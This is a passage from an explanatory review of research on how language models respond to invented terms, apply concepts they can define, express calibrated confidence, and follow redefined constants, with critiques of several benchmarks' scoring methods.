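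Web search makes the task easier, because a search for an invented term often finds nothing. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with search abstained more in many cases, although they did not measure the effect. They expect search to help less with rare terms, which may produce a few misleading matches, and with languages with less text online. Some hospitals and government offices also cannot let a model search the web.

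### False premises in longer questions

An invented term may appear in the middle of a conversation about a real subject. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, tested how nine models handle this, using eight concepts, including natural selection, recursion and the derivative. GPT-5.1 acted as the interviewer and asked for the main idea, then an example, then a checkable detail such as a date. Its fourth question introduced something invented, usually an expert such as "Professor Eleanor Vance" but sometimes a concept such as "the Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. A fifth question followed up on the answer. Baxi repeated the interviews with less and less of a reference text, down to none, and had three judge models score each answer's accuracy and coherence.

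Baxi combined the scores into an index of robustness and concluded that rejecting the invention strongly predicts a high index. But accuracy on the fourth question reportedly correlated at −0.82 with the index, so models that handled the invention more accurately tended to get lower index scores.

The formula probably explains much of this. It divides by a term that includes a model's average factual accuracy on its less coherent answers, so greater accuracy there lowers the index. For GPT-5, that accuracy is 0.98 and the index is 0.53, which Baxi labels "brittle". If the accuracy were 0.50 and nothing else changed, the index would rise to 0.85. Baxi recalculated the ranking without the fourth question and found it stable, but greater accuracy on the other questions still lowers the index.

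The interview method is more useful than the ranking. Accuracy varied 2.5 times as much on the fourth question as on the first, so the invented claim distinguished between models that gave similar explanations of the real concept.

Newer models have taken a related test, BullshitBench v2 (2026), written by Peter Gostev and published by Arena, a company that compares AI models. Its 100 questions combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Three judge models classify each response as clearly rejecting the question, raising some objections but still engaging with it, or treating it as valid.

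Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, GPT-5.4 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%, down from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it made the results worse in several model families. Arena suggests that training models to solve problems may lead them to try to answer a question without checking whether it makes sense.

These scores partly reflect how models respond to nonsense after noticing it. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent analysis, points out that the test rewards a clear refusal to engage, so a model that identifies the problem and then tries to help could score lower than one that stops there. All 100 questions are nonsense, so the test cannot show whether the top models also reject unusual but sensible questions.

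### Signals of familiarity inside a model

A model may define a term it doesn't know even though its internal activity differs from when it processes a familiar one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, most of them inactive at any moment. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

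Some signals were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one signal was active for "Yellow Submarine" and another for "Turquoise Submarine". The same signals distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of entity.

The researchers then changed the strength of the signals to test whether the signals affected the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. Because the signals came from the base model, the researchers suggest that later training taught the assistant to use an existing mechanism when deciding whether to refuse.

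That mechanism does not guarantee an honest answer about what the model knows. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity that it didn't know, it still leaned toward "yes". Strengthening the "known" signal made it lean only slightly further toward "yes".

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows an even clearer gap between internal activity and behavior in four Polish models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and measured how concentrated each model's internal activity was before it began its answer. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about invented ones, the models refused only twice and hedged once.

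The measure also separated famous people and places from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, so it appears to detect familiarity rather than existence. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an invented term can be familiar. A fictional city from a well-known film may appear often in a model's training text, so a test of unfamiliar terms should exclude such names.

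A model can also be familiar with a term and still be wrong about it. Brzezinka found that the measure was much worse at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes. One reason, according to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), is that when a model builds a false answer from real associations with a subject, its internal activity closely resembles correct recall. If a model confuses the false positive rate with the false discovery rate, both terms would probably score as familiar, so a familiarity measure is unlikely to catch the mistake.

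Ferrando et al. and Brzezinka tested names of people, places and works, so it is uncertain how well their signals would detect invented technical terms. The PhantomBench term "pericline circuit", for example, is made of real words, and a model may recognize the words without having seen them together. Jung and Gonen found that models were somewhat more likely to treat an invented concept as real when it resembled the real one it was derived from, but the correlation was only 0.21.

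## Stating a definition compared with using it

With real terms, unlike invented ones, a model may give the correct definition and then misapply it, so a test of definitions alone can overstate how well the model can use the terms. Mancoridis and colleagues found a large gap between defining terms and applying them in models from 2024 and early 2025, although parts of their measurement are open to objection.

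### Why an exam for people may not test a model

An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. In their notation, f(x) is the verdict that someone's interpretation of a concept gives on a question x, f* is the correct interpretation, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which the following is true:

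if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. For example, suppose people compute the false positive rate by dividing false positives by one of three totals: real negatives, flagged cases or all cases. Given 60 false positives, 950 real negatives, 100 flagged cases and 1,000 total cases, they would answer 6.3%, 60% or 6%, respectively. This single question is a keystone set because only someone who interprets the rate correctly would answer 6.3%.

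The inference fails if the test-taker can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't. A model might answer 6.3% when given a table, yet divide by the flagged cases when the same counts appear in a paragraph about spam filters. None of the three human interpretations fits both answers. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. The model's interpretation f matches f* on every keystone question but differs from it elsewhere. An exam built for people is a valid test of a model if models can misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can. Otherwise, a score of 95% on the exam predicts a score of about 95% on similar questions, but doesn't predict performance on other tasks.

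Mancoridis and colleagues use a correct definition as the keystone. This gives people too much credit, because students can memorize a definition without being able to apply it. *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024), a review of research on teaching, notes that students also choose right answers for wrong reasons. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition may not be enough, since a student might be able to state the quadratic formula without having used it yet. They therefore simulated larger keystone sets that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions.

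That simulation was a strict test, however, if a model had to get all ten cases right. Assuming independent errors, a model that classifies 90% of cases correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

### The test of 32 concepts

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku and the slant rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2-VL 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model defined each concept once, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves, judging 94.2% correct.

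The models then had to classify examples as true or false instances of the concepts, generate new examples under set constraints, and edit examples so that they became, or stopped being, instances. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to complete such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft". It then correctly answered that these words don't rhyme.

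The potemkin rate measures how often a model misapplies a concept it has defined correctly. Over all seven models, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating examples and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would get half of the classifications right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make a rate of 1 mean chance performance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so 40% of the generated examples and 40% of the edits were wrong. The models had the lowest error rate on classification, even though its potemkin rate was the highest.

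The next table undoes the doubling and averages the seven models' error rates in each field.

| Field | Wrong classifications | Wrong generated examples | Wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The errors follow no single pattern. Models were best at classifying examples from game theory and worst at generating them, while the reverse was true for psychological biases. This suggests that the error rates depend heavily on the tasks, as well as on how well the models understood the concepts.

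The game theory tasks could be hard even for someone who understood the concept. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can gain without another losing. Another asked for a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with a given probability. This requires choosing the other player's payoffs so that their two actions are equally good at exactly that probability, and an algebra mistake makes the example wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory that counted toward their rates. They may have lacked the concepts, or they may have been poor at meeting several numerical conditions at once. About 80% of the edits were also in game theory, so the overall rate of 40% for editing mostly describes that field.

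The test of psychological biases has a weak answer key. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each poster showed a given bias, and the majority verdict was treated as the correct answer. It is often debatable whether a worried post shows, say, the spotlight effect, which is overestimating how much other people notice you. The psychologists also saw a definition of the bias next to each post, but the models' question, as quoted in the paper, only named the concept.

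Wrong labels make a good model look worse. If a share l of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes, and the measured error rate is a, the true error rate is

e = (a − l)/(1 − 2l)

If a tenth of the labels for psychological biases were wrong, the true rate would be 31% rather than the measured 35%. If a fifth were wrong, it would be 25%. Label errors could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it. They matter less in game theory, where economics PhD students wrote the examples to be clear cases. The models still misclassified about a fifth of those examples.

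It is unclear how well people would do on the same tasks. To address the worry that the tasks were too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues print mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, such as the failed rhyme. Each example is convincing, but without a group of people who took the whole test, the examples don't show how much of the 27.5% or the 40% is specific to models.

### Checking a model against itself

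A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or it may apply different ideas at different times. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts. In separate queries, they showed each model each of its own examples and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of cases in which the two answers conflict, again doubled so that a score of 1 corresponds to chance.

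| Model | Incoherence score | Share of conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 10% |
| GPT-o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.13 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| GPT-o3-mini | 0.03 | 2% |

Two of the models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, almost never contradicted themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than chance on game theory. Reasoning is probably not the only cause of the difference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not reason before answering, also rarely contradicted itself.

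Like agreement between samples, a low rate of self-contradiction does not show that a model has the right concept. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on 2% of its own examples but misclassified about 24% of the examples that people had written or labeled.

The researchers also built an automatic test that needs no human labels for the new questions. The model first answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If it is right, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and grades its answers in a separate query. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake and grades that. The test counts a potemkin whenever a grade differs from the expected one. The potemkin rate, which is twice the share of unexpected grades, averaged 0.62, so 31% of the grades were unexpected.

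Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. They argue that if the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and a model that understood the concept would have got both right. The bound misses every case in which the model approves a wrong answer.

Conflicts can have causes other than a misunderstood concept, which the argument assumes is behind all of them. The grader had to reject an answer if any part of its reasoning was faulty, so a slip in arithmetic would count too. A model might also try to insert a subtle mistake but still produce a correct answer. If it then rightly approved that answer, the test would record a potemkin. There is some reason to suspect such causes in o3-mini's result, since 33% of its grades were unexpected although it hardly ever contradicted itself on the 32 concepts.

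### Potemkin or polyphonic understanding

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept that models can explain a concept yet fail to apply it, but they reject the conclusion that the understanding is an illusion. They argue that a language model contains many mechanisms working in parallel, none of which controls the rest. One mechanism may support explaining a concept while another controls its use. They call such a system polyphonic, meaning many-voiced.

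A clear example comes from research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. That method is correct and also gives 95, but the model had not used it.

On this view, a model can give a wrong answer even when it contains a mechanism that would give the right one. The mechanism may stay inactive, it may work from a garbled version of the case, or the model may be unable to do enough computation. Other mechanisms may also outweigh it. Queloz and Beckmann cite work in which models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

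They apply this to GPT-4o's failed rhyme. The model could explain the scheme and recognize that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so it had the relevant knowledge in some form, but that knowledge did not control what it wrote. They concede that the model's answers alone cannot show which possible cause was responsible.

The two accounts disagree less than their labels suggest. Mancoridis and colleagues also concluded from the incoherence test that models hold conflicting versions of a concept, and both accounts imply that a model can define a concept well and still use it badly. The accounts differ over the remedy. If the concept is missing, the model needs to learn more, but if other mechanisms override the concept, it may be enough to change how the model uses what it has already learned.

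If models misapply concepts mainly because they do too little computation before answering, models that reason first should do much better. The results for DeepSeek's two models only partly fit this prediction. The reasoning model, R1, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples, compared with about 24% for V3. But the two did about equally badly at generating examples (39% and 38% wrong), and R1 was worse at editing (52% wrong, compared with 36%). The comparison is rough because each model generated only one example per concept.

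No one seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin test on models from 2026, so its rates may not apply to current ones. Related evidence is mixed. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, the newest being GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did well at recalling facts and recognizing known vulnerabilities, and much worse at evaluating designs and creating secure systems. Some decline is unsurprising, since those tasks demand far more than the correct use of one concept. When Wu and Xiao redefined familiar words, GPT-6-astra almost always applied the new meaning, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often did not. The gap between stating a definition and using it has probably become small for the strongest models on simple cases, but some models in use in 2026 still had it.

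### An unpublished physics test

Physics teachers have long used tests that ask students to apply concepts instead of defining them. A concept inventory is a standard set of multiple-choice questions about the basic ideas of a subject, and its wrong options often correspond to common misunderstandings. These inventories are mainly used to compare teaching methods, according to Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*. They gave GPT-4o a large collection of the inventories as images. In every subject except laboratory skills, GPT-4o outperformed the average undergraduate who had taken the relevant course. It did worse on questions that required reading an image.

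Many of these inventories have circulated for years, so the questions may have been in a model's training data. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this by using 21 questions on relative motion that nobody had yet put online. In December 2025 and January 2026, they gave each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, as a screenshot that included its drawing. Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. Only the Gemini models had reasoning switched on in this comparison. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 got 85% to 86%.

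The 30 runs also give a sampled confidence for each question. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had an average sampled confidence of 88% over the 21 questions, and its most common answer was right on 16 of them (76%). It was therefore overconfident by about 12 points, although with only 21 questions a gap of that size could be due to chance. Its AUROC was 0.79, so agreement between runs helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash's most common answer was right on every question, and its sampled confidence averaged 96%.

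GPT-5.2's most common answer was wrong on five questions. Tufino and colleagues read the model's description of each drawing and its reasoning, so they could distinguish misread images from faulty physics.

| Question | Runs choosing the same wrong option | Main cause | Right without reasoning | Right with high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: speed of a drone seen from a boat | 100% | Misread image | 0% | 13% |
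| 15: liquid on a frictionless slope | 93% | Misread image | 7% | 90% |
| 16: liquid on a slope with friction | 70% | Misread image | 3% | 13% |
| 21: orbital motion | 57% | Faulty physics | 43% | 93% |
| 20 | 47% | Misread image | 10% | 50% |

Question 4 is the most extreme case. A boat moves along a river while a drone flies straight across it, and the question is how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. Because the two directions are perpendicular, the speed seen from the boat is

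√(v_drone² + v_boat²)

The drone's speed seen from the boat is always greater than its speed seen from the bank, and 84% of the students chose that answer. GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 runs that one cannot tell without knowing the speeds, so its sampled confidence was 100% and its accuracy was zero. In every run, it had wrongly described the drone as flying partly along the river. For that path, the speed seen from the boat could be higher or lower, so the model's conclusion followed from its description. It would be a mistake to count this question as conceptual miscalibration, because the model applied the concept of relative velocity correctly.

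The errors in physics look different. On question 21, GPT-5.2 described the drawing correctly but made a mistake afterward. On question 17, about a pendulum in free fall, it answered correctly in 60% of the runs and in the others denied that the pendulum could keep moving in a circle. The runs disagreed considerably on both questions, so sampled confidence gave some warning, and the errors nearly disappeared once the model could reason. Two questions are too few to establish a pattern, and the wording of another question produced a conceptual error with almost no disagreement between runs.

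Tufino and colleagues also report that the models' wrong answers were more concentrated than the students', which they take as a sign that the errors have different origins. This comparison needs care because it sets 30 runs of one model against 267 people, and a single student who answered the same question 30 times might repeat the same mistake every time. A stronger sign is that GPT-5.2 did not favor the students' most popular wrong option on any of the five questions. This fits the warning from Mancoridis and colleagues that options written to catch human misunderstandings may miss those of a model. Here, however, most of the errors began with the drawings.

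### The "comoving" case

The inventory's first question refers to a reference frame fixed to a body. The Italian original uses "solidale al corpo", which the English version translated as "comoving". With that word, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs. When the researchers replaced it with "attached", the model answered correctly in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models were right every time with either word. Among the students, 87% had answered correctly.

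According to Tufino and colleagues, GPT-5.2 took "comoving" in a specialized sense from special relativity. In that field, physicists often use the word for a frame that moves at constant velocity and matches a body's velocity only for an instant. If the body accelerates, that frame soon moves differently from one attached to the body.

This is the study's clearest error about the meaning of a term, because changing one word nearly removed it. The model may not have been wrong about what "comoving" means, since the specialized sense exists and the translators had chosen a word that suggests it. Its mistake was being almost certain that the word had this sense in a question that otherwise concerned classical mechanics. A calibrated model would have divided its answers between the two readings or pointed out the ambiguity.

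Rewording the question reveals a problem that repeating it would have missed, since the repeated runs agreed almost completely. If the model chose the same wrong option under both wordings, pooling equal numbers of runs for "comoving" and "attached" would lower its sampled confidence in that option from 97% to about 58%. A tester should therefore ask about each concept in several wordings and replace the key term with an equivalent phrase in at least one of them. The pooled figure measures the model's confidence across wordings rather than in its answer to a single question, which is closer to what users need because they don't all choose the same words.

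### Misconception or ignorance

A wrong answer can come from a false belief or from a guess. Physics teachers want to tell these apart because a student with a false belief has something to unlearn. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) proposed a simple method, the certainty of response index, in which students answer a multiple-choice question and rate their certainty from 0 (a total guess) to 5 (complete confidence). A rating above 2.5 counts as high certainty.

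| Answer | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Lucky guess | Knows the concept |
| Wrong | Lack of knowledge | Misconception |

The same table could sort a model's errors about definitions. A model that gives the wrong denominator for the false positive rate with 95% confidence would have a misconception, while one that gives it with 30% confidence would not know the definition. Only the confident errors make a model overconfident. They also give the user no warning, whereas a user can act on a model's doubt.

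In *Confidence versus Performance as Indicator of the Presence of Alternative Conceptions*, Potgieter, Malatje and colleagues (2010) gave 33 South African physics students 20 mechanics questions and asked them to explain each answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 3. The students got 57% right and rated their confidence at 2.2 on average. The researchers compared index scores with the written explanations and found that the raw scores led to inaccurate conclusions.

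One likely reason is that 28 of the 33 students had an average confidence above the middle of the scale. A fixed cutoff at the midpoint would then turn nearly every error into a misconception. The index worked better after the researchers converted both scores with the Rasch model, which puts people and questions on one scale:

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

They converted the confidence ratings in a similar way, so that they could compare confidence on each question with the level expected from its difficulty. This kind of correction is even more necessary for language models, because many of them rate almost everything at 90% or higher. A tester could compare a model's confidence in each wrong answer with its usual confidence on questions of similar difficulty.

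Hull, Jansky and Hopf (2022) gave students three questions about radioactive decay that looked different but had the same solution, that decay happens at random. If confident students had settled ideas, they should have answered the three questions more consistently than less confident students. The researchers found no significant correlation between confidence and consistency. They concluded that it is premature to call an idea a misconception, meaning a stable false belief, just because a student is confident in it.

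The index could mislead a tester about GPT-5.2's answers to the drone question. The model gave no confidence ratings, but its 30 identical wrong answers would count as high certainty, so the tester would diagnose a misconception about relative velocity. Only the model's description of the drawing revealed the real cause. Right answers can mislead too. On question 15, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the drawing in 23 of 30 runs and still chose the right answer every time.

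In a three-tier test, students give an answer, a reason and a confidence rating. In a four-tier test, as *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* explains, they rate their confidence in the answer and the reason separately, since they may be sure of the answer but unsure why it is right.

### From a definition to its use

The potemkin results give a rough idea of how much confidence should drop between stating a definition and using it. The seven models got 94.2% of definitions right, so they would have been calibrated on definitions if they had stated 94% confidence in each one. A user who then expected 94% accuracy when the models used the definitions would have been overconfident by about 22 points for classifications and about 34 points for generated examples.

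The error rates cover only concepts that the models had defined correctly, so a user who looked up the definition and confirmed it should still have expected 27.5% of the classifications to be wrong. A correct definition also could not have shown which concepts the models were likely to misapply, because all but about 13 of the 224 definitions were correct.

These figures indicate how much a user should trust the models, but they don't show whether the models were miscalibrated, because neither Mancoridis and colleagues nor Tufino and colleagues asked for confidence ratings. A model that gave 94% confidence for a definition and 72% for a classification could be calibrated on both.

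The four-tier format suggests a way to test this. For each concept, a tester would ask a model for a definition and a confidence rating, then present ten cases in separate conversations and ask for a verdict and a confidence rating on each. The cases should use several wordings and require no images or long calculations, so that errors reflect the model's grasp of the concept. The tester would compute separate Brier scores for the definitions and the cases, then measure how well confidence in each definition predicts whether the verdicts on its cases are right. An AUROC near 0.5 for that prediction would mean that a model's confidence in a definition does not help predict which concepts it will misapply.

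## Quantities, units and formal definitions

When a term names a quantity, different wrong definitions tend to produce different wrong numbers, so a tester can often infer the definition a model used from its answer. The mistake may be in the denominator, the population, the unit, the time window or the level of classification. Wu and Xiao found a time-window error with a contract that defines "Term" as the period from its signing date to its end date. They asked GPT-5.6-terra when the required insurance had to be in force, and it answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

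### Recomputing the answer

Suppose a town has 200,000 residents, of whom 150,000 are licensed drivers. In 2025, road crashes there killed 36 people, 24 at the scene and 12 in hospital within 30 days. Fifteen of the 36 died in the first half of the year. A tester gives a model these figures and asks for the town's road death rate in 2025. The usual definition is deaths within 30 days of a crash, per 100,000 residents. The tester calculates the rate under that definition and under each likely alternative.

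| Definition | Calculation | Deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual definition | 36/200,000 | 18 |
| Wrong denominator (drivers) | 36/150,000 | 24 |
| Wrong population (deaths at the scene) | 24/200,000 | 12 |
| Wrong time window (January to June) | 15/200,000 | 7.5 |
| Wrong unit (rate per million, labeled per 100,000) | 36/200,000 | 180 |

A model that answers 24 has probably divided by the number of drivers. An answer of 16 could come from two mistakes combined, since 24/150,000 is 16 per 100,000. An answer of 19 fits none of these definitions, which suggests an arithmetic error or a misread figure.

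A match can also be a coincidence, especially if the tester tries many definitions and accepts rough agreement. Suppose wrong answers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a tenth of the right answer to ten times it. If the tester tries ten rival definitions with a tolerance of 10%, up to 44% of these answers would match at least one by chance. With a tolerance of 1%, the maximum is about 4%.

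The tester can confirm a suspected definition by changing one figure. Lowering the number of drivers to 120,000 leaves the correct rate at 18 but raises the rate per driver from 24 to 30. If the model's answer also rises to 30, it is almost certainly dividing by drivers.

The same calculation can be used to measure confidence by sampling. If a model answers 24 in 15 of 20 samples, its confidence in the driver-based definition is 75%, even if its arithmetic is always correct. Asking only how sure it is of "24" would mix its confidence in the definition with its confidence in the division, so the tester should ask about each separately.

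A numerical answer marked wrong may be correct, which is worth checking before looking for a definition error. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) collected 1,000 answers in scientific notation from each of five small open systems. The automatic marker rejected 4,260 of the 5,000, but 4,017 of those contained the right value in a form the marker could not parse, such as "1.494 x 10^4 liters". Only two answers were wrong by an exact power of ten, the usual sign of a unit error. The paper does report a pattern of power-of-ten errors in a separate test of unit conversion.

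An answer can also fall between two definitions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models on physical quantities in video clips, with a reference measurement in the prompt to set the scale. If a model fully used the reference, multiplying it by ten would multiply the answer by ten, but for four of the eight models the answer typically grew only about fivefold. Two models showed knowledge of the relevant law when asked by what factor an outcome would change, with no units involved. Matching single answers to the exact values that rival definitions give would classify these errors as wrong values, while changing the reference reveals that the models only partly use it.

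### Counting species in a genus, family and order

Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and families into orders. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) uses this hierarchy to test how models express uncertainty about counts. DanRKAlex asked six models how many species particular groups of birds contain. For each group, each model gave a low estimate with a 10% chance that the true count is no higher, a middle estimate, and a high estimate with a 90% chance that the true count is no higher. The models answered about each group in a separate session, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another.

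A genus cannot contain more species than its family, nor a family more than its order. An answer that breaks this rule must be wrong somewhere, whatever the true counts are. DanRKAlex found only two clear violations, both by Claude Haiku 4.5. A more common error, made by Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, was to treat a genus and its family as the same size. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did not make this error. DanRKAlex confirmed the difference by reading the models' reasoning.

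The rule against larger genera cannot catch this error. Suppose a genus has 10 species and its family has 250. A model that answers 250 for both has broken no rule, but recomputation shows that its answer for the genus fits the family exactly. (Some families do have only one genus, so equal counts are not always a mistake.)

The weaker models also undercounted some groups for which the answer key included extinct species. They may have counted only living species, which would be an error about the population being counted. DanRKAlex tested this by asking about an entirely extinct group. The answer was not zero, so the models did not always exclude extinct species. A sharper test would be to recount each group without its extinct species and check whether the new totals match the models' low answers.

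For some bird groups, the correct count depends on the classification used. The answer key was version 15.2 of the IOC World Bird List, which its editors revise twice a year. Three other major world lists differ slightly from it in aims and taxonomic philosophy. DanRKAlex deliberately included disputed groups, such as the hawk genus *Accipiter*, and did not tell the models which list the answers came from.

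A model could therefore be uncertain about which list applied, even if it knew every list by heart. Suppose one list gives a genus 10 species and another gives it 50, and each is equally likely to be the answer key. DanRKAlex scored the estimates with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. For a count, it is

CRPS = Σₓ (P(count ≤ x) − oₓ)²

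where oₓ is 1 if the true count is at most x and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A model that puts all its confidence on 50 scores 0 if the key says 50 and 40 if it says 10, for an average of 20. A model that puts half its confidence on each count scores 10 either way. The score rightly rewards the divided answer, but someone who saw only the wide range of estimates might conclude that the model knew little about the genus. Naming the list and its edition in the question would remove this source of uncertainty.

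Opus 4.8 had the best CRPS overall and on the disputed groups, while Sonnet 5 did best on the undisputed ones. These rankings are weak evidence because each model gave only 54 sets of estimates. For a perfectly calibrated model, the true count should fall between the low and high estimates about 80% of the time, or for 43 of the 54 groups, but chance could easily produce anything from 37 to 49. DanRKAlex estimated that it would take about 1,000 questions to tell Sonnet 4.6 from Opus, and more than 3,000 to tell Sonnet 5 from Opus. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, another account of the results, reports that 22 of Sonnet 5's 28 answers were both coherent and right, compared with 19 of Opus's, a difference that could also be due to chance.

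The same post raises the question of whether the models understood what the three percentiles meant. None of them put the estimates in the wrong order, but that is only weak evidence that they understood. GPT-4o had the lowest expected calibration error of the six models, but only because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy.

### Redefined constants and units

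In the tests so far, the model had to work out which definition applied. Researchers have also told models to use an unusual definition and checked whether they did. Answers are simple to recompute in these tests because the tester knows both the assigned value and the usual one.

The best-known early version is the "Redefine" task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse. One of its 1,244 items redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. People agreed with the answer key on every sampled item. In every family of models, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in over half of the families it did no better than chance. The proposed explanation is that larger models learn the usual meanings more firmly and so rely less on the prompt. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) found a similar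 failure in programming, where models ignored an instruction that swapped the names of two standard Python functions.

Early results suggested that the problem could be fixed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks in the collection fell with model size and then recovered in the largest models. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks showed a steady decline.

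Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, tested 19 models on a harder version of the task. They gave 15 constants new values that were close to the usual one (π = 4.5), far from it (π = 500) or negative (π = −10). They also redefined one constant as another, for example π as Planck's constant. For each constant, they set an easy question (usually asking for its first digit), a short calculation and a problem with several steps. They called a response "anchored" if it gave the answer that was correct before the redefinition.

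The effect of size was clearest on the hardest problems, after the researchers replaced a constant with one of a very different magnitude. These are the results for three Llama models, with 15 problems in each cell.

| Model | Right with usual values | Anchored, free answer | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 |

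The multiple-choice options included the usual answer, which may have made it more tempting. Part of the trend may reflect ability, because a model that cannot solve the original problem is unlikely to give the original answer after a redefinition. The short calculations showed the opposite trend, with anchored free answers falling from four for the 8B model to one for the 405B model.

Some of the anchored answers to the hard problems are also defensible. One problem asks for the diagonal of a square with sides of 5 units, which is 5√2, or about 7.07. After Stringli and colleagues redefined √2 as the electric permittivity of a vacuum, about 8.85 × 10⁻¹², the expected diagonal became 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ units. But giving a symbol a new value does not shrink the square, and many people would still answer 7.07. The same objection applies to a question about the Earth's surface area after a change to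 π, but not to questions about a constant's first digit. On those questions, Claude Opus, an older model, still gave the usual answer in 7 of 15 cases after a swap.

Stringli and colleagues also conclude that larger models show more "false confidence", but they measured refusals instead of confidence. On free-answer questions, refusals to accept the redefinition made up 56% of Llama 8B's wrong responses and 1% of Llama 405B's. A model that refuses to treat π as 500 may have high confidence in the usual value of π, so refusal rates are weak evidence about calibration.

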